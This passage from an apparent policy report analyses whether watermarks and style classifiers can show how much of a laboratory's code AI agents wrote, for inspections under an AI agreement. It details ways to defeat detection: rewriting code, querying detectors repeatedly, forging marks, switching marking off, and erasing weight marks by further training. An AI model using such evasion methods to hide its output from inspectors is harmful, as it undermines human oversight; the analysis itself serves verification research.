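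*SynMark* (Xu, Liu and Yin, 2026) addresses the problem of changed context. A small neural network reads the code written so far and assigns it to one of four states. The researchers train it on pairs of programs that do the same thing but look different, such as a function before and after renaming, so that matching points in the two programs get the same state. The software then combines the key with the state, instead of with the preceding tokens, to choose which tokens to favour and which part of an 8-bit message to write.

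If an engineer renames every variable, the detector should still compute the same states and look for the same favoured tokens. A second network, used only for detection, corrects the evidence from each token and learns how much weight to give that evidence after edits.

Xu and colleagues report the share of message bits that the detector recovers correctly, where guessing would give 50%. For code by CodeLlama-7B, it recovered 88.5% of the bits before any edits and 82.3% after every identifier was renamed. For DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, the figures were 87.0% and 83.8%. Restructuring the code did more harm than renaming. For OpenCoder-1.5B, one to three changes to code structures such as loops and conditions lowered the share from 80.3% to 64.2%.

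A single wrong bit can identify the wrong model, so an inspector would need every bit of the message to be correct. If errors in different bits were independent, the detector would recover all eight bits of CodeLlama's message about 38% of the time from unedited code and 21% of the time after renaming. It would recover OpenCoder's whole message from restructured code about 3% of the time.

The experiments also suggest that tying the mark to the program's meaning does not help it survive renaming. When Xu and colleagues removed both new networks, the detector recovered 67.5% of the bits after renaming. Adding back the network that assigns states left this figure unchanged, and adding the second network raised it to 77.6%. With restructured code, however, the states raised recovery from 55.1% to 60.3%.

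SynMark's tests used the same types of edits as its training, so they don't show how well the method handles unfamiliar ones. Xu and colleagues also explicitly exclude complete regeneration by another model. The detector outputs a message for any code it receives, marked or not, so an inspector would first need another way to tell whether the code was marked.

### Can any watermark survive a determined rewrite?

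*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under two assumptions, what it calls strong watermarks are impossible. A strong watermark would survive any changes that someone with realistic computing power could make without significantly worsening the output. A weak one survives only specified changes, such as a limited number of edits.

The proof assumes that the detector rarely flags unmarked work. Such a detector can flag only a small share of all the good answers to a request, so someone who could move from a marked answer to a random good one would almost certainly end up with an unmarked one. The new answer doesn't have to mean the same thing. For an essay, any other essay that would get the same grade is enough.

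The two assumptions are that the person removing the mark can judge whether an answer is as good as the original, and that they can make random changes that often preserve quality and, over many steps, can lead to almost any other good answer. They don't need the key or a model as capable as the one that wrote the text.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on news passages written by Llama2-7B. The average z-score for the green-list watermark fell from 6.2 to 1.6, and the scores for two other schemes also ended below 1.7. GPT-4 rated the changed passages only slightly worse than the originals on average.

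The assumption about judging quality is somewhat easier to meet for code than for essays, because a programmer can run tests. But tests miss many faults. A subtle mistake in training code might pass all of them and still ruin an expensive run, so a laboratory would have to check a rewrite carefully before relying on it.

The assumption that other good answers can be reached is harder to meet with small changes. *Sandcastles in the Storm* (2025) formally requires that, at every relevant level of quality, any acceptable answer can be reached from any other through acceptable steps, and that the process does not get locked into a regular cycle. Changing code one token at a time often fails this requirement, because renaming a variable in one place breaks the program until it is renamed everywhere else. Changes that respect the program's structure avoid this problem, and a model that can rewrite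 a whole function correctly can skip the intermediate steps.

The assumptions therefore hold for code to the extent that models can rewrite it well. Zhang and colleagues predicted that both would become easier to satisfy as models improved, and Choi and colleagues' survival rates fit that prediction. The argument doesn't apply where only one good answer exists, but Zhang and colleagues point out that such an answer can't carry a watermark. In the 200-token function, the watermark depends on the 40 free tokens, which a rewriter can also change.

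Choi and colleagues warn that someone who can repeatedly run changed versions of a file through the detector could use the results to find a version that passes. Xiang Li gave 樊 the same reason for OpenAI's decision not to open its detector to the public. In an inspection, this risk is a reason not to let the laboratory run the detector itself, even though the laboratory would then not have to give the inspector access to its model.

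## What a detected watermark shows about authorship

Suppose a detector flags a commit, and the inspector wants to conclude that an AI agent wrote the change. She has to accept several separate claims to get there:

1. The score is not a false alarm.
2. The pattern comes from the model whose key she tested, and nobody forged it.
3. The model produced these tokens for this change, and nobody copied them from elsewhere.
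4. The model wrote the change, as opposed to polishing an engineer's code.
5. It was working as an agent, and not just answering questions in a chat window.

The score is direct evidence only that the detection isn't a false alarm. Anthropic says its own watermark shows that "Claude was likely involved with the content at some point" but can't distinguish what Claude wrote from what it heavily edited. *Watermarking: from Impossibility to Auditable Compliance*, cited as *Watermarking* (2026), says that a positive result identifies the mark of a particular provider, model version and key, but does not establish who submitted, edited or endorsed the text.

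### Four commits

An engineer writes the 200-token function by hand and asks a model to tidy it. The model copies much of it unchanged, and copying leaves almost no watermark. If the model makes fresh choices at 20 of the 40 free tokens, about 18 of those will be green, along with about 10 of the 20 it copied. That total of 28 gives a z-score of 2.5, the same score the function had when an agent wrote all of it and later edits disturbed half of the free tokens. The detector can't distinguish these two histories, though a cap on agents' work would presumably treat them very differently.

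It isn't known how often a detector flags human-written code that a model has tidied. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) point out in *Watermarks Without Verification* that a false positive rate applies to text with no watermark. Human writing that a model has edited falls between unwatermarked and fully watermarked text, and they found few published error rates for it.

Another engineer pastes in a function from a programming forum, where someone had posted Claude's answer to a question. The detector correctly finds Claude's watermark, but nobody at the laboratory used an agent. The watermark contains nothing about the user, the organisation or the conversation, so the inspector can't tell where the function came from. Nemecek and colleagues note that a provider could give each customer a separate key, and the matching key would then identify the customer. That would solve the inspector's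 problem, but many of Claude's users feared this kind of tracing when Anthropic announced the watermark.

In a third case, an agent works out a faster way to load training data and writes 200 lines of code. An engineer reads them and types a new version from memory. The commit may carry no detectable mark, although the design is the agent's. Watermark detection can't settle whether the commit should count against the laboratory, so the people drafting the agreement have to decide.

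An agent might spend a night tracing a fault that has been ruining training runs, then fix it with a commit that changes `<=` to `<`. This one-token change is far too short to test for a watermark, yet it may be the agent's most valuable work that month.

A genuine mark on an agent's code doesn't show that the agent wrote every line of the current version. If an engineer changes a learning rate in a marked script from 0.001 to 0.01, the script will still test positive, and the agent may be blamed if the run fails. In *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call the deliberate version of this "piggyback spoofing". They propose adding a second mark, with its own key, that is fragile enough for visible changes to disturb it. The detector then reports a text as intact, tampered with or unmarked. An "intact" result would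 help an inspector, but most code in a repository would count as tampered with after a few months of ordinary revision.

### When the detector finds nothing

A missing mark is even harder to interpret. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says that Claude's own output may test negative if it is short, heavily edited, or written before Anthropic added marking. For some older models, such as Claude Opus 4.6, the mark may also be unreliable when the user changes the temperature or a similar setting. Code from another company's model would test negative too, because it wasn't marked with Anthropic's key.

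The higher the detection rate, the more a negative result should lower the inspector's estimate that an agent wrote the commit. Suppose agents wrote half of a laboratory's commits and the false positive rate is 1%. If the detector flags 80% of agents' commits, the chance that an agent wrote an unflagged commit falls from 50% to about 17%. If it flags only 30%, the chance falls to about 41%.

For short code, 30% may be optimistic. Nemecek and colleagues had two open models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, solve 364 programming problems with and without SynthID-Text. Detection had an AUROC of 0.55 for one model and 0.57 for the other, barely better than guessing. Between 25% and 31% of the programs were identical, character for character, with and without the watermark. These results are much worse than the 50% detection rate that Meta's researchers measured for SynthID-Text on short Python programs.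 Part of the reason may be that Nemecek and colleagues averaged the scores, while Google also supplies a trained detector. Their programs were also short, and fewer than 1% of Gemma's reached 200 tokens.

### A thousand commits

How strongly a flag indicates that an agent wrote a commit also depends on how common agents' commits are. Suppose the inspector tests 1,000 commits with a false positive rate of 1%. If agents wrote 50 of them, the 950 that people wrote produce 9.5 false alarms on average, however good the detector is at finding agents' code. The table compares this with a laboratory where agents wrote 900.

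| Commits agents wrote | Detection rate | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are right | Share of unflagged commits that agents wrote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80% | 40 | 9.5 | 81% | 1% |
| 50 | 30% | 15 | 9.5 | 61% | 4% |
| 900 | 80% | 720 | 1 | 99.9% | 65% |
| 900 | 30% | 270 | 1 | 99.6% | 86% |

When agents wrote 50 commits and the detection rate is 30%, about four in ten flags are wrong, which is far too many to justify accusing anyone. The inspector could use a stricter threshold that lowers the false positive rate to 0.1%, but if the scores follow a bell curve, this would also cut the detection rate to about 10%. About 84% of flags would then be right, but she would find only five of the 50 commits.

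When agents wrote 900 of the 1,000 commits, nearly every flag is right, but even without a detector, any commit the inspector picked at random would have a 90% chance of being an agent's. Most of the unflagged commits are agents' work too.

A cap on agents' share of the work would probably apply to laboratories closer to the second case, since models already write most of the code at the major AI companies. A waiting period for a new model is closer to the first case, because forbidden commits should be rare.

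### Estimating the share without judging single commits

Under a cap, the inspector may not need to know who wrote any particular commit. She needs the share that agents wrote, and she can estimate it even with a poor detector. Call the share s, the detection rate d and the false positive rate a. The detector flags a fraction d of the agents' commits and a fraction a of everyone else's, so the overall flag rate is

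f = s·d + (1 − s)·a

Solving for the share gives

s = (f − a) / (d − a)

Suppose the detector flags 155 of 1,000 commits, with a detection rate of 30% and a false positive rate of 1%. The estimated share is (0.155 − 0.01) / (0.30 − 0.01), or 50%. With sampling error alone, the estimate would fall within about 8 percentage points of the true share 95% of the time. At a detection rate of only 5%, that margin would grow to about 26 points, but testing 10,000 commits would reduce it to about 8.

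*Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks* (Han and Hashimoto, 2026) traces this formula to a survey method from 1965. People may lie when a survey asks whether they have used illegal drugs, so the method has each person randomise their answer, for example with dice. A "yes" then proves nothing about the person who gave it, but the researcher knows how often the dice produce a false answer and can still work out how common drug use is in the group.

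Han and Hashimoto used the same principle to design a watermark that is deliberately too weak to expose any single text. The software writes a complete answer and uses the key to assign it a colour, green or red. It always keeps a green answer, but at one of the privacy settings they tested, it keeps a red one only 37% of the time and otherwise starts again. If half of all possible answers are green, about 73% of marked answers will be green, compared with 50% of unmarked ones. In tests on ordinary web text at this setting, the estimated share of marked texts was typically off by about 4 percentage points.

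A laboratory might accept a watermark more readily if it doesn't identify individual engineers. But if the scheme uses an ordinary hash to assign each text a colour, changing one character gives the whole text a new random colour, so the scheme suits finished essays better than code that people keep editing.

The most important of the formula's several assumptions is that the error rates are known. Suppose agents wrote half of the commits and the inspector believes the detection rate is 30%, but edits have lowered it to 20%. She will estimate that agents wrote 33%. An error in the false positive rate matters most when agents wrote little. If their true share is 5% and the false positive rate is 3%, not the 1% she believes, she will estimate nearly 12%.

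The inspector can measure the false positive rate on the laboratory's older, unmarked code. To measure the detection rate, she needs commits that she knows agents wrote, with the same mix of lengths and the same amount of editing as the rest. The laboratory would have to supply these commits or let her produce them. It would benefit from making them easy to detect, because an inflated detection rate lowers her estimate of how much of the code agents wrote.

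The margins of error are also valid only if the results for different commits are independent. But false alarms can cluster, and one widely copied template can push many commits over the threshold together. If flags came in groups of ten, 1,000 commits would give only about as much information as 100, and the 8-point margin would grow to about 25 points. The margins also require that the inspector choose commits at random from the full history and that each commit be either an agent's or a person's.

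Many commits will mix human and model code, so someone checking a commit might prefer to estimate how much of each file a model wrote. *Optimal Estimation of Watermark Proportions in Hybrid AI-Human Texts* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) proves that ordinary green-list scores can't determine this share on their own. Suppose 60% of the tokens in a long file are green. Two explanations fit that count equally well. A model may have written the whole file, but with so little freedom in choosing tokens that only 60% were green. Or it may have written a quarter of the file with enough freedom to make 90% of its tokens green, while the rest of the file is 50% green by chance.

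Gumbel-max gives each token a continuous score, and under mild conditions the spread of those scores contains enough extra information to separate such cases. Li and colleagues also note that it can be possible to estimate a total even when the individual marked passages can't be found. Their method estimates how much of the marked evidence survives. After people have edited the file, that is less than the share of tokens the model wrote.

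### Who holds the key

These calculations assume that whoever runs the test is honest. In most schemes, the provider uses the same secret key to write and read the mark, so it keeps the key to itself and tests text on request, as Anthropic does for selected organisations. In *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models*, Fairoze, Garg and colleagues see two problems with this: the person asking has to show the provider a text that may be confidential, and the provider may have an interest in the answer. They compare the arrangement to a court asking the accused whether a text carries the accused's own watermark.

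Nemecek and colleagues found that no outside body audits how companies manage their keys or calibrate their detectors. People can challenge a result only with the provider's own tools.

An inspector who had the key would not need to trust the provider, but she could forge marks, so the laboratory would have to trust her. Publishing the key would let anyone forge them. Forgery would be tempting where an agreement allows one model and forbids another. A laboratory with the older model's key could put that model's mark on code from a new model still in its waiting period. It could also mark so much code written by its engineers that nobody took flags seriously.

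Some forgeries don't need the key. Luan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VOW*, used a detection service's answers to assemble text that passed as watermarked, and this worked against all three green-list detectors they tried. A positive result is therefore good evidence only if the key has stayed secret and whoever wrote the text couldn't experiment with the detector.

If code could come from several providers' models, an inspector who doesn't know which one wrote a file has to test it with every provider's key. *ByteMark* (2026) proposes a common watermark under one shared key, which a single test could detect. But every provider holding that key could imitate the others' marks.

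### Checking a result without seeing the key

Fairoze and colleagues replace the shared secret with a digital signature, which only the provider can create but anyone can check. The model first writes a stretch of text normally. The software hashes that text, signs the hash with the provider's private key and adds error-correcting bits. It then hides the result in the text that follows by resampling each block of tokens until the block's hash matches the next bit. The detector reads the bits back and checks the signature with a public key.

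Nobody can make a new signed text without the private key, though someone can still paste a long enough piece of a genuine one. The main problem for code is the length of a digital signature, which is usually several hundred bits. The 200-token function has 40 free tokens and could hold perhaps a few dozen bits. Luan and colleagues name code completion as a use for which such marks are too long.

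Their own system, VOW, keeps the mark short and the key secret. The provider first publishes a signed record that fixes the key, without revealing it, and the exact test. Detection then takes four steps:

1. The inspector lists each distinct pair of a token and its preceding context, and disguises the pairs with random numbers.
2. The provider applies its key to the disguised pairs and returns the results, with a proof that it used the key in the published record.
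3. The inspector checks the proof, removes the disguise and learns which pairs are green.
4. She counts them and calculates the odds herself.

The provider learns how many pairs there were but not what they contained. It can refuse to answer, but it can't pass off a false answer as true. In tests on 200-token texts, VOW detected 99.4% of the marked ones, with six false alarms per million unmarked texts. Detection rates would be much lower for short code, because VOW is still a green-list watermark and depends on the model having several suitable tokens to choose from.

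Another approach is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that someone did a calculation correctly without revealing a secret used in it. *PVMark* (Duan, Xiang and Zhang, 2025) uses one to prove that the holder of a secret key ran the detector correctly.

*Robust and Secure Code Watermarking for Large Language Models via ML/Crypto Codesign* (Zhang, Javidnia and colleagues, 2025) presents RoSeMary, a system built specifically for code that combines such a proof with a watermark added after the code is generated. One neural network embeds a secret message in a program by renaming variables and changing its syntax, and a second network extracts the message. If someone questions where a piece of code came from, the model's owner converts the code into a list of numbers that summarises its features. The owner then proves that the second network extracts the secret message from those numbers with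 no more than an agreed share of wrong bits. The numbers and the permitted error are public, while the message and the second network stay private. The system reached an AUROC of 0.97, and checking a proof takes at most 120 milliseconds.

An inspector would need more than this proof. The proof starts from the list of numbers, so she must also check that those numbers describe the code in front of her. The owner must also have committed to the message and the network beforehand. Otherwise, the owner could run the network on an engineer's code and claim that whatever message it outputs is the original.

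RoSeMary also suits a different dispute, in which an owner wants to prove that its model produced some code. A laboratory under inspection that runs its own model usually wants to show that the model did not produce the code, and it can decline to produce a proof. VOW fits an inspection better because the inspector can see a refusal and calculates the result herself, whether it is positive or negative. However, no form of cryptography can show whether a model wrote a function or only tidied it.

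### Guessing from style

Style-based attribution avoids the custody problem because it needs no key and, in principle, no help from the laboratory. In *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer*, Bisztray, Gruschka and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to recognise which model wrote a C program. They made 4,000 variations of 300 programming tasks and gave each to eight models, which produced 32,000 programs. The classifier distinguished GPT-4.1 from GPT-4o with 97.6% accuracy and identified the right model out of five with 95.4% accuracy. Distinguishing such closely related models is impressive, but the collection contained no human code, so the results don't show whether the classifier could recognise an engineer's work. The training and test sets may also have contained programs written for nearly identical tasks.

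A classifier may learn what a program does instead of how its author writes. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Code Fingerprints*, tried to separate the two. They had DeepSeek, Claude, Qwen and ChatGPT solve the same tasks, and collected 91,804 programs in four languages. Their system turns each program into a list of numbers, estimates the part that different models' solutions to the same task have in common, and subtracts it. It then identifies the model from what remains. The design is sensible, but the system always chooses one of the four models, so it would also attribute code written by a human engineer to one of them.

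*SIEVE* (2026), a tool for collecting code from GitHub, includes a classifier that distinguishes human code from AI code. On 11,419 test samples, about half of them AI-written, it caught 97% of the AI-written ones, and 93% of its flags were right. These figures imply a false positive rate of about 8.5%. At that rate, a smaller share of its flags would be right where AI-written code is rarer. If agents wrote 50 of 1,000 commits, the classifier would raise about 81 false alarms, and only about 38% of its flags would be right. For a watermark detector that missed 70% of the agents' commits but had a false positive rate of 1%, 61% of flags would be right.

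The comparison reverses for estimating a share. With SIEVE's error rates, 1,000 commits would give a margin of error of only about 3.5 percentage points if agents wrote half of them. But those error rates may not hold at the laboratory. The test samples came from the same nine models as the training samples, and SIEVE's developers say the results don't establish how the classifier would do on other models. The "human" samples came from repositories created after January 2024, so AI may have written some of them.

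*Code Detectors Have a Half-Life* (Djire, 2026) shows how badly such a classifier can fail on a different collection of programs. GPTSniffer, a detector built to recognise ChatGPT's code, had scored about 0.95 out of 1 in its original evaluation, on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. ChatGPT was one of the seven code generators in Djire's test, yet GPTSniffer and a second detector, DetectCodeGPT, labelled almost everything AI-written, including the human solutions, of which there were only 18. Because the generators were several years old, the test is better evidence that detectors don't transfer between collections of code than that newer models have become harder to detect.

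Djire also asked general-purpose models who had written each program. Given the same instructions, GPT-5-mini was right 76–96% of the time, depending on the generator, and Claude Sonnet 5 was right 33–71% of the time.

Rewriting code also makes style detectors less reliable. Bisztray and colleagues cite a study in which the same kind of score fell from 0.95 to 0.65 after another model paraphrased the code.

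Unfamiliar models are a particular problem for inspections because a leading laboratory may use models that it hasn't released. To train a classifier to detect such a model's code, the inspector would need samples that only the laboratory could provide, so the method would still require the laboratory's cooperation. Engineers who read AI-written code all day may also begin to write like it, so their old code might no longer be a good guide to the false positive rate.

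*Who Wrote This?* (2026) argues that style alone can't establish a document's history. It recommends keeping evidence as the work is done, such as drafts, notes and records from authenticated workspaces, and suggests asking authors to explain their work. An inspector who doubts a commit could ask the engineer why a loop ends where it does, but an engineer who had carefully read code written by an AI agent could probably answer that too.

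## When the inspected party runs its own models

A detector can only find a watermark that someone has added. A laboratory that runs its own models decides whether to add one, and it may have a reason not to if it is subject to a limit on agents.

### The switch-off argument

The objection has four premises:

1. Whoever runs the model adds the mark.
2. The inspected party runs its own models.
3. It may gain by hiding how much its agents do.
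4. The inspector can't see whether marking was on when the code was written.

If all four are true, unmarked code tells the inspector nothing about who wrote it.

Google's published software supports the premise that whoever runs the model adds the watermark, since watermarking is a configuration setting. Christ, Gunn and colleagues note in *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* that anyone who has the code for this kind of watermark can rewrite the sampling step and get the unmarked model back "with no loss in quality".

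The leading laboratories run their own models, and a laboratory without one can download an open-weight model, whose weights are public. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, counted almost 200,000 models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, with over 200 million downloads. As for motive, Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect some parties to see a strategic benefit in breaking an agreement. The inspector can ask to see the watermark's configuration when she visits, but that doesn't tell her what it was before the visit.

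In the earlier example, agents wrote 900 of a laboratory's 1,000 commits. With a detection rate of 30% and a false positive rate of 1%, the detector flags about 271 commits if marking is on. If marking is off, it flags about 10, all false positives, which is about how many it would flag if people had written all 1,000 commits.

Partial marking causes a similar problem. If agents wrote a share s of the commits, and a share m of the agents' commits carry the mark, the flag rate is

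f = s·m·d + (1 − s·m)·a

where d is the detection rate and a the false positive rate. Only the product s·m appears in the formula, so testing more commits can't separate the two. With the same error rates, a flag rate of 15.5% fits a laboratory where agents wrote half of the commits and all of their work is marked. It fits equally well if agents wrote everything and half of it is marked.

This is also bad for an honest laboratory. If its engineers wrote the code, it can't prove this with a clean test result, because a dishonest laboratory could produce the same result.

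A genuine mark is still evidence that a model was involved, whatever the laboratory says. But an inspector who has only the marks a laboratory leaves in will mostly catch careless laboratories.

Four approaches might make watermarking work in this case. Developers could put the mark in the model's weights, a model could inherit it from marked training data, inspectors could check which software the laboratory runs, or an agreement could require the laboratory to account for all its unmarked code.

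### Marks in the weights

If a model's weights themselves favour certain tokens, ordinary sampling software produces marked text, and there is no separate setting to switch off.

Christ and colleagues designed such a mark and proved it "unremovable" under certain assumptions. The last layer of a language model computes a score for every token and can add a fixed number, called a bias, to each score. Christ and colleagues add a small random amount to every bias, and the list of these amounts is the key. To test a text, the detector adds up the amounts for all the distinct tokens in it. The total should be near zero for unmarked text, but it grows with the number of distinct tokens in marked text.

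The proof treats the biases of a model with n tokens in its vocabulary as a point in n-dimensional space. Marking the model moves the point by a distance proportional to √n. Someone who has only the marked model doesn't know which direction the original is in, so to remove the mark they have to move the point much farther, by a distance proportional to at least n/√(log n). For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that is about 70 times as far, ignoring constant factors, and a change that large should ruin the model's writing.

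The guarantee assumes that the person removing the mark has limited knowledge. Christ and colleagues point out that, without this assumption, someone could train another model instead of altering the marked one. A frontier laboratory can do that, but it usually wouldn't have to, because it trained the marked model and can keep a copy of the weights from before the marking. The proof doesn't cover someone who already has those weights.

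The guarantee is also weak for short texts. At one strength that Christ and colleagues discuss, it means little for texts with fewer than about 125 distinct tokens. In their tests, the vast majority of the roughly 300-token answers had fewer than 100 distinct tokens. Code constantly repeats names and symbols, so a short function would have even fewer.

*OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) presents a newer design that is easier to detect. It adds a fixed matrix to the layer that turns the model's internal state into token scores. The matrix uses the rough meaning of the preceding text to select from 254 green lists, and raises the scores of tokens on the selected list. Several lists can be partly active at once. The detector runs the text through both the marked and the original model and measures how much more likely the marked model was to write it.

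This detector found 92% of the marked Python samples from one model and 84% from another, with a false positive rate of 0.1%. An ordinary green list added during sampling reached 49% and 41%. But most of the improvement comes from the detector, because the ordinary green list reached 92% and 87% when Bakshi and colleagues tested it with the same detector. The two models date from 2023 and generated code at a temperature of 1, which makes the code easier to mark. The team did not test whether the marked programs worked.

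### Do weight marks last through further training?

Laboratories rarely leave a model alone. They train it further on new subjects, compress it, or merge it with another model by combining the two sets of weights. Gloaguen and colleagues marked Llama-2-7B in several ways and measured how many 200-token news-style texts a detector could still find after such changes, with a false positive rate of 5%. Compression did little harm, but further training did a lot. A step here is one update of all the model's weights:

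| Mark | Before further training | After 500 steps on web text | After 2,500 steps on web text | After 2,500 steps on mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list, learned from a marked model | 99% | 35% | 22% | 55% |
| KTH, an unbiased mark learned the same way | 81% | 9% | 10% | 12% |
| Christ and colleagues' mark | 98% | 24% | 23% | 51% |
| GaussMark, random noise added to some of the weights | 99% | 48% | 29% | 66% |

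Each figure comes from only 100 texts, so small differences mean little. The mathematics column looks better partly because the test still used news texts. Gloaguen and colleagues found that a mark fades faster in text on the same subject as the further training. This is a problem for inspections, because a laboratory that wants better coding agents will train them on code.

Later experiments show the same pattern. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues, 2026) reports that further training cut detection from about 98% to 15–25% for text on the subject of the training and to 28–40% for other text, at a false positive rate of 1%. After Bakshi and colleagues trained their two watermarked models to follow instructions, the detector still found nearly all of the news-style texts, but only 70% of one model's answers to instructions and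 45% of the other's.

Xue, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMarkX*, explain why further training weakens the mark. Ordinary text contains both favoured and unfavoured tokens, so training on it teaches the model to stop preferring the favoured ones. Training on marked text preserved the mark. Their method trains the model and the detector together and prepares the model for changes that would erase the mark. Its detection rate was 70% after 300 steps of further training and 37% after 1,500, with a false positive rate of 5%. The best earlier methods they tested reached 48% and 23%.

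Some evidence, however, suggests that durability may well improve. *MarkTune* (2025), which builds on GaussMark, reports that its mark is "very robust" to attacks by people who have the model's weights. Gloaguen and colleagues also found that a small model kept its mark better when it had learned the mark from about 9 billion tokens of text instead of the usual 40 million.

But durability hardly matters for a laboratory that makes its own models. A cooperative laboratory can add the mark again after each round of training, and an uncooperative one can run the unmarked version, however durable the mark is. Researchers developed these methods for an honest developer who releases a model to users who might misuse it. Xue and colleagues, for example, assume that the owner keeps both the unmarked model and the detector private, but in an inspection the owner is the party under suspicion.

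Weight marks are more promising when the inspected party downloads someone else's marked model. That party may never have had the unmarked original, and may weaken the mark only by accident, through ordinary training. But weight marks can't help with models that are already public without a mark, and Bakshi and colleagues say their method doesn't apply to such models.

To rely on a weight mark at a laboratory that trains its own models, the inspector would need proof that the marked weights are the ones in use. With that much access, she could also check the sampling software, so an ordinary watermark would be enough. A weight mark would still have an advantage if someone copied the approved weights to a computer that no inspector watches, because the copy would keep producing marked code until further training removed the mark.

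### Marks inherited from training data

Developers often train one model on another's answers, a process called distillation. If those answers are watermarked, the new model may become slightly more likely to produce the tokens that the watermark made more common, even if nobody intends it to.

Sander and colleagues tested this in their work on TextSeal. They had a 14-billion-parameter model write solutions to 5,000 mathematics problems, then trained a 3-billion-parameter model on the solutions that passed a quality check, about 2,000 to 2,400 for each watermark. At each position in these solutions, they gave the smaller model the preceding text, recorded the token it ranked most likely, and used the key to score that token. They counted repeated cases only once to avoid mistaking copying for a learned preference.

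All three watermarks tested left a trace. For TextSeal, the probability of scoring that high by chance was less than 1 in 10^109.

That number comes from a very large amount of text, between 1.4 and 2.2 million scored tokens per test. It is equivalent to a z-score of about 22. If the z-score grows with the square root of length, reaching 4 would take roughly 45,000 to 70,000 tokens, and a 200-token function would give a z-score of only about 0.25. These estimates are probably generous, because the researchers tested the model on the same texts it had trained on.

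The test shows that a model learned from marked text, which could matter if an agreement forbade training on a restricted model's output. It doesn't show who wrote a commit, which is what the inspector wants to know. To run the test, the inspector would need the key, the marked training texts and the new model's predictions, and the laboratory would have to supply at least the predictions.

A laboratory that distils its own models can also turn off marking before the older model writes the training data, so the new model does not inherit the marks. Inherited marks are more useful to an outside provider that wants to know whether a customer has trained a rival model on its answers.

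### Checking which software runs

Inspectors could instead try to confirm that the laboratory always runs its models with approved software that adds the mark. If that worked, they would know marking was on, and the premise that they can't tell would no longer hold.

Scher and Thiergart describe one possible tool, the trusted execution environment, which is a protected part of a chip. It can run only code that both sides have approved, and it doesn't reveal the data inside. They propose using it to verify that the model a country submits for evaluation is the one it actually uses. The same tool could hold the watermarking software and the key, but Scher and Thiergart warn that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state.

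Inspectors could also rerun a sample of the declared work. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, discuss secure computers for doing this and devices that record the data passing between chips. A watermark suits this check fairly well. Under a scheme such as Gumbel-max, the same request always produces the same answer, so an unmarked answer would fail to match when the inspector repeats the request. If a scheme adds fresh random numbers, those would have to be recorded too. Tiny numerical differences between chips can also change an answer, a problem that Baker and colleagues discuss.

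The inspector wouldn't need to repeat many of the recorded answers. If watermarking was turned off for 1% of them, a random sample of 300 would include at least one unmarked answer about 95% of the time.

The record has to be complete, though. Baker and colleagues separate two tasks: checking that declared chip use follows the rules, and checking that there is no undeclared use. For the second, their proposals cover operations that use thousands of chips for several months and deliberately exclude smaller ones. Writing code takes far fewer chips than training a frontier model. As an invented example, suppose one server writes 1,000 tokens a second, and an agent uses 100,000 tokens of reasoning and testing for each commit. The server could then produce about 860 commits a day, so a threshold designed for training could miss a lot of automated programming.

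Scher and Thiergart make a similar point about monitoring what models do after training, which is difficult because inspectors have to know about every running copy. They suggest using strong security to keep a model's weights inside one data centre and watching that centre closely. This could work for a laboratory's best model, but it wouldn't cover an open-weight model that anyone can download.

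If inspectors had this kind of access, they would have little need for the watermark. Approved software that can add a mark can also record what the model writes. Inspectors could then compare each commit with the record, even for a twelve-line change too short for a detector. They might not need to look at the code at all, since an agreement could limit how many tokens agents may write for research and the approved software could count them.

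A watermark might still be useful because a complete record would contain the laboratory's unpublished research, making it an obvious target for spies. Checking for a watermark doesn't require such a record, although the inspector would still have to test the code somewhere secure.

### Making the laboratory account for unmarked code

An agreement could also put the burden of proof on the laboratory. It could require every permitted agent to mark its code and treat any unmarked code as written by a person, a claim the laboratory would have to support with evidence of human labour. If the laboratory switched off the mark, it would then have to show that its staff had time to write the code.

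Arms control has a precedent for shifting the burden in this way. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors can presume a violation when a party refuses to cooperate, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or that the agreement can make the refusal itself a violation. Scher and Thiergart discuss a similar method for chips called compute accounting. A data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, inspectors check the entries, and the chip-hours left unaccounted for must be too few for a forbidden training run. Here, engineers' working hours would replace chip-hours.

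The rule can't depend on testing one commit at a time, because detectors miss too much marked code. In the laboratory where agents wrote 900 of 1,000 commits, a 30% detection rate would leave 630 of the agents' commits unflagged even if every one were marked. An honest laboratory would then have to name human authors for commits that agents wrote.

It would be better for the laboratory to declare who wrote each commit. The inspector could test the declared agent commits as a group to see whether the detector flags them about as often as it should. She could then compare the declared human commits with the number of engineers and the hours they worked.

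She would have to allow for very productive engineers. Suppose the laboratory's engineers write H lines of code in a year, and the rule allows up to 3H before she asks questions. Agents could then write another 2H under the engineers' names, two thirds of all the code declared as human, without exceeding the limit. If agents wrote 90% of the declared code, the total would be 10H, far over the limit. The rule is therefore best at exposing large-scale automation and poor at enforcing a tight cap. It would be nearly useless for enforcing a 14-day waiting period, since engineers could plausibly write much more code than usual for two weeks.

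The watermark helps little here. The inspector doesn't need it if the laboratory admits that an agent wrote the code, and a laboratory that lies can leave it out. Only the comparison with working hours can expose that lie. For that comparison, the inspector would need staff lists, working hours and perhaps a record of each file as the engineer typed it. If she had a reliable typing record, she would know who wrote the code without a watermark.

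The mark would be more useful where the laboratory is honest but some of its employees are not. An engineer who is behind schedule might let an agent write a change and declare it as her own. She doesn't control the software that runs the model, so she can't switch off the mark. If she did this ten times and the detection rate was 30%, the detector would flag at least one of the commits about 97% of the time, assuming the results are independent. Ten commits that she really wrote would produce at least one flag about 10% of the time, so a single flag should only be a reason to talk to the engineer. This check would help a laboratory keep its own promises, which is a more modest goal than proving to a rival state that it has kept them.

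### What proposals for verifying agreements rely on

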